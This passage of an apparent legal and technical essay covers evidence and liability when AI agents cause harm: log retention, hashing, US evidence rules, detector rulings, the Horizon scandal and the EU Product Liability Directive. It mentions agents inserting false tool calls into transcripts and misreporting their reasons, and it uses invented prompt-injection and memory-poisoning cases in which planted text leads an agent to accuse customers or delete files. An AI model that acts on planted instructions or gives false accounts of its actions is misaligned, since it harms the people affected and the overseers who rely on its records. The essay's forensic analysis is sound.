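A complete log of the mail assistant would contain the correspondence of every customer who wrote to the firm, most of whom would have no connection to any incident. A thief who copied the log would have all of that correspondence. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal information, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the most useful evidence may also include trade secrets. The six-month minimum retention period in Article 19 applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

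Storage can also become expensive if the software saves the full context at every step, because an agent sends most of the same text to the model again each time. Suppose a run takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 characters. Saving the full context each time would take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million characters. If the software saves each passage once and refers to it afterwards by its hash, the text takes only 100,000 characters. For an agent that makes 72 such runs a day, six months of text would shrink from about 33 gigabytes to 1.3. Cost is therefore a weak reason for an ordinary business not to log its agent's text, though it may matter to a provider with millions of customers.

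Privacy can conflict with a tamper-evident log, because deleting a customer's email from a hash chain would break the chain. The firm can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain, so that it can delete the text without breaking the chain. If the mail server still has a copy of the email, the hash can confirm that the assistant read that version, but if no copy survives, nobody can rerun the assistant with the same text.

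A plain hash does not fully hide short or predictable text. Anyone could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers and look for a match, so the software should combine the text with a secret key before hashing it. If an agent paid the wrong account, an investigator with access to the key could still check whether the account number came from a stranger's email by hashing the number in the email and comparing it with the hash in the log.

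The records a firm needs to keep depend on how much harm an agent can do. For an agent that only summarises public web pages, hashes and a few days of text may be enough. If an agent can send money or write to customers, the case is stronger for keeping its full context window for as long as complaints usually take to arrive. That period still won't be long enough for poisoned memory, since an instruction planted in March may cause the agent to send a harmful letter in June. The firm should keep the source of each memory entry for at least as long as the agent can load that entry.

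## What courts can do with this evidence

A judge first decides whether to admit an agent's log as evidence. A jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much weight to give it. Liability depends separately on what the law requires the injured party to prove. A firm might have to compensate a customer its assistant accused of fraud, even if the firm proves that a stranger's email led the assistant to make the accusation.

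A defamatory statement has to reach someone other than the person it is about, so in the invented mail case, a letter sent only to the accused customer would not be enough for a defamation claim. Suppose the assistant also sent a copy of one letter to the customer's employer, and the customer sues the firm in a US federal court.

### Authentication and hearsay

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For machine records, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the process that produced them and showing that it gives an accurate result. For example, an engineer could explain how the assistant's software writes each tool call to the transcript. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to provide this explanation in a written certificate instead of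 in court. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, usually by showing that the copy's hash matches the original's.

These rules are easy to satisfy. If an administrator deleted the entry about the stranger's email before anyone copied the log, the copy's hash would still match. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a certificate under Rule 902(13) also leaves the other side free to object that the information is unreliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an October 2025 memo to the committee on whether to abolish that rule, because its reference to an accurate result mixes up authenticity and reliability. According to the memo, abolition could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records.

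Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so an automatic log entry such as "09:14, email 4471 opened" is usually not hearsay. Whether people's words in the log are hearsay depends on who offers them and why. The customer can use the firm's system prompt against the firm, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when an opponent offers them. The firm can offer the stranger's email to show that the assistant received an instruction, because the firm isn't trying to prove the email's accusation.

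The hearsay exception for business records admits entries that a firm routinely made at the time of the events, based on information from someone with knowledge of them, unless the other side shows that the entries are untrustworthy. It could cover an employee's regular notes on each letter the assistant sent, but it would not normally cover an account of the incident that the firm compiled for the lawsuit.

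### Expert evidence

Under Rule 702, a party offering an expert opinion has to show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging a method, including testing, known error rate, peer review and general acceptance. The rules would probably apply to the main kinds of evidence in the mail case as follows.

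| Evidence | Authentication | Hearsay | Expert reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory log | Engineer's testimony or a certificate | Automatic entries usually are not hearsay; people's messages may be | Not needed to show what the log contains; needed for an expert's opinion about the cause |
| Stylometric opinion | Proof of where the disputed and comparison texts came from | The expert testifies and faces cross-examination | Validation on similar texts, with error rates |
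| Detector score | Proof of which text and which version of the detector produced it | Probably not hearsay, since no person made the statement | Applies if an expert relies on the score; unclear if a lay witness reports it |
| Replay experiment | Proof that the saved context and model match the incident | Outputs of the reruns are probably not hearsay | Enough runs, suitable controls and an explanation of any differences from the original run |

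*Daubert* also requires expert evidence to fit the dispute. A detector score would fit if the firm claimed that an impostor had typed the letter, but not if the parties disagreed only about what led the agent to write it.

Courts have sometimes admitted part of a stylistic analysis. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge let an FBI expert describe similarities between the defendant's known writings and the disputed ones, but barred the expert from testifying that the defendant wrote the disputed ones. Under a similar ruling, an analyst could show a jury misspellings that appear in both a suspect's writing and MJ Rathbun's persona file, but could not testify that the suspect wrote the file.

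A replay experiment is the most useful of these for proving cause, but the other side can challenge it on many points. US courts generally expect an experiment that re-creates an event to use substantially similar conditions. An expert would therefore have to defend the reconstructed context, the mock tools and, above all, the choice of model if the provider had retired the original. The customer's expert should get the same materials and be able to repeat the runs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect findings from black-box testing to be the hardest to get admitted. They think providers' findings may be much better supported but difficult to explain to a court.

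Experts also need to keep records of their own use of AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case in which an investment expert had checked his calculations with a chatbot. He could not recall his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources and methods. The court rejected his valuation as unreliable and speculative, though the valuation also had other faults. An expert who uses a language model to search a log for the cause of an incident should expect to be asked for the same details.

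Showing that an injection was possible does not prove that one happened. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A firm that wanted to show a jury how readily assistants follow instructions in planted emails could face the same objection unless it had found such an email in its own inbox.

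### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI system's output, but it may not apply when an employee with no technical knowledge reports that a detector scored a letter at 100%. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to this kind of output.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and to consult technical experts on a revised draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the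 wider project on AI rules.

Commenters on the proposal disagreed about whether it is needed. One witness in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had found no case in which a party tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association think the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, since the rule would also cover older technology such as facial recognition.

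The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether opponents and independent evaluators can access the system. An ordinary log entry would fall outside the rule because a witness would not need expertise to report it. The rule would probably cover a detector score and a language model's diagnosis of which step in the log caused the accusation.

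The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems, then use the hearsay exceptions to decide which statements to admit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, which no current rule squarely prevents. Under his proposal, if a manager at the firm testified that "the assistant told me it was following the stranger's email", the firm would need an exception. That requirement seems sensible, because models often leave out or misreport their reasons. The committee, however, thinks the hearsay rule is unsuited to AI because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

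A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence. A party who alleged that generative AI had fabricated an item would first need evidence sufficient to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists signs of fabrication that the committee's reporter has suggested, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. These would also help in testing a log, but the draft rule would not cover a log that an administrator had edited by hand. The committee has not approved the draft. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who responded had seen anyone challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake.

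### Rulings on AI detectors

Most disputes that have tested AI detectors involve students. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial judge annulled a university's finding that a first-year student had used AI to write an essay. Turnitin's detector had scored the essay 100%. The student's parents ran it through two other detectors, and both scored it 0%.

The judge ordered the university to remove the violation from the student's record, without deciding which detector was right. She found that the university had ignored the parents' results, denied the student an adviser, and let the officer who issued the decision also rule on the appeal. After the finding, the professor had emailed the student encouraging him to contest it, and the judge thought this undermined the accusation.

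Haishan Yang, a student expelled from the University of Minnesota over alleged AI use in an exam, lost a comparable case. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court found substantial evidence for the university's decision. According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, the disciplinary panel had relied on faculty members' knowledge of AI writing, the consistency of the evidence and Yang's changing explanations. When Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel "does not create new evidence".

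A few live answers would have proved little. Yang's side could have made a stronger case by conducting and documenting an experiment before the hearing, with enough runs to show how often ChatGPT produced answers like his.

GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), published on a commercial site, lists one clear win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases. According to the tracker, every decision so far has depended on whether the process was fair, and no court has ruled a detector itself unlawful. The judges were mostly reviewing whether an institution had acted reasonably, which is easier to establish than whether a machine wrote a text. The rulings are therefore weak precedents for a trial in which a jury must decide who wrote an accusing letter.

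Complaints outside the courts have followed a similar pattern. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the student ombudsman for England and Wales found that a university had not properly considered a student's planning notes. The university then reconsidered and found no misconduct. In the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, the University at Buffalo said that instructors need more than a detector's result to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities.

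### Blaming the software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's error, although the airline had given it no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot, on Air Canada's website, had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

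Providers have had more success. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without anyone having to establish why the model had generated the false claim. It found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and that the host had proved neither fault nor damage.

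No court appears to have decided whether an operator's instructions, the model itself or injected text caused an agent's harmful output. *Moffatt* and *Walters* suggest this is partly because a court can often decide who has to pay without answering that question.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. From the mid-1980s, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice, and the older presumption applied again.

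Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who run its local branches, because its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. More than 900 people were convicted, including those in cases brought by other prosecutors. Defendants could see the figures for their own branches, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records of the system's faults. A defendant who wanted to challenge the legal presumption that the computer was working correctly therefore had to ask the prosecutor for the evidence.

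In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew, and had in effect made defendants prove that the losses were not real. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024 but did not change the presumption.

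An employee of the invented mail firm could be in a similar position. Suppose the firm's log shows an order from the employee to accuse customers of fraud, and the firm reports the employee to the police. Only the firm has the memory files, the mail server's records and the history of edits to the log. If the court presumes the log is correct, the employee has to raise doubts about a system the firm controls.

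The presumption also suits agents poorly because it concerns malfunction, and an assistant that follows instructions in a planted email may be running as its developers built it. The log can also be misleading when the logging software works correctly, as happened when some of OpenAI's agents put false tool calls into their transcripts.

In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall recommended a two-stage procedure. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose known faults, error reports, security records and audits. If this material raised doubts or did not exist, that party would then have to prove that the evidence was reliable. The mail firm's disclosure could include earlier injections and a list of everyone with permission to edit the log.

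In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that the change cover evidence that software generates, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's log contains both, since the stranger's email is recorded and the assistant's summary of it is generated. If the summary left out the planted instruction, that could be more damaging than an error in the recorded email.

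### When records are missing

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept the records for current or expected litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them.

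Suppose the mail assistant runs on OpenClaw, which by default deletes its context window recordings after 14 days. If the customer threatens to sue on day 10 and the firm leaves automatic deletion on, it risks an order under the rule, and a heavier penalty if it did so deliberately. If the first complaint arrives on day 20, the firm has probably broken no duty. If the provider still has a copy, the text isn't lost. The rule doesn't cover a context window that the software never recorded, so a firm that logs very little from the start may be safer in court than one that logs everything and deletes it carelessly.

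The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some claimants more help. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't negligent. Member states have to transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

Suppose a household buys an agent to organise its files, the agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction, and it permanently deletes the family's photographs. The directive would work as follows:

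1. Under Article 9, the family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.
2. Under Article 10, the family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
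3. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whatever the family could not prove.
5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive presumes that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements, and its recitals apply this presumption to products that lack logging functions required by law. This could strengthen the AI Act's logging duties once they apply to high-risk systems.

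However, the directive does not cover many of the harms that agents cause. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. A false accusation, a leaked file or a payment to the wrong account would not normally qualify by itself. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with disclosure rules and a presumption of causation for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The accused customer would therefore depend mainly on national law. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt, which could matter for a family that installed such an agent itself.

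### Liability when an injection is proved

Courts often hold a firm liable in negligence for harm by a third party if the harm was foreseeable and the firm failed to take reasonable precautions. Prompt injection is well known, and the mail firm's assistant reads strangers' emails, yet the firm let it send accusations that no one had checked. Proof that the email caused the letter might even help the customer by showing which precaution the firm failed to take.

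Data protection law puts more of the burden of proof on the firm. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, and that it does not escape liability merely because an outsider obtained the data. The hack alone didn't prove that the measures were inadequate. If a planted email made the assistant leak customers' files, the firm would need evidence of its safeguards as well as of the injection.

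Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive likewise prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to the injured person because a third party contributed to the damage. The family with the deleted photographs could recover in full if the agent's vulnerability to planted text was a defect. The manufacturer might argue that nobody has found a complete cure for prompt injection. But the directive's scientific knowledge defence, where a country allows it, depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and this vulnerability has been publicly known for years.

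Attribution still affects how serious the wrong was and who finally bears the cost. If the firm ordered the accusation knowing it was false, it could face much higher damages than if it had been careless about security. If the firm paid the customer, it may also try to recover the money from the stranger or the provider. But it may never find the stranger, and its contract with the provider may limit any claim.

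### How much proof is enough

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that each necessary fact is more likely than not. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% probability that the firm ordered the accusation, 35% that the email caused it and 25% that the model produced it unprompted. A customer who has to prove that the firm ordered it will lose, but one who only has to prove that the firm's assistant sent it will win, because that is true under all three explanations. The customer may also win in negligence if a human check on outgoing accusations would have stopped one caused by the email or produced by the model unprompted, since those two explanations have a combined probability of 60%.

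The choice of legal claim can matter more than additional forensic evidence. Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that MJ Rathbun's operator ordered or approved the attack, which would not meet the civil standard of proof. A claim that the operator carelessly released an agent with a combative persona file would not depend on that estimate.

US law requires stronger proof in some civil cases. A public figure who sues for defamation has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A log showing that the operator read and approved a draft could be decisive.

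Prosecutors in a criminal trial must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including the defendant's intention or knowledge for most serious offences. Courts do not express this standard as a percentage, but a 20% chance that a planted email caused the agent's act, if real evidence supported it, would almost certainly be enough to acquit an operator accused of ordering it. The same operator could lose a civil case on identical evidence. To convict, prosecutors would need the operator's messages to the agent, or reruns in which the agent repeated the act without the email but not without the operator's instruction. If the operator had deleted the messages, that might itself be evidence of guilt, but only if prosecutors could rule out the software's routine clean-up.
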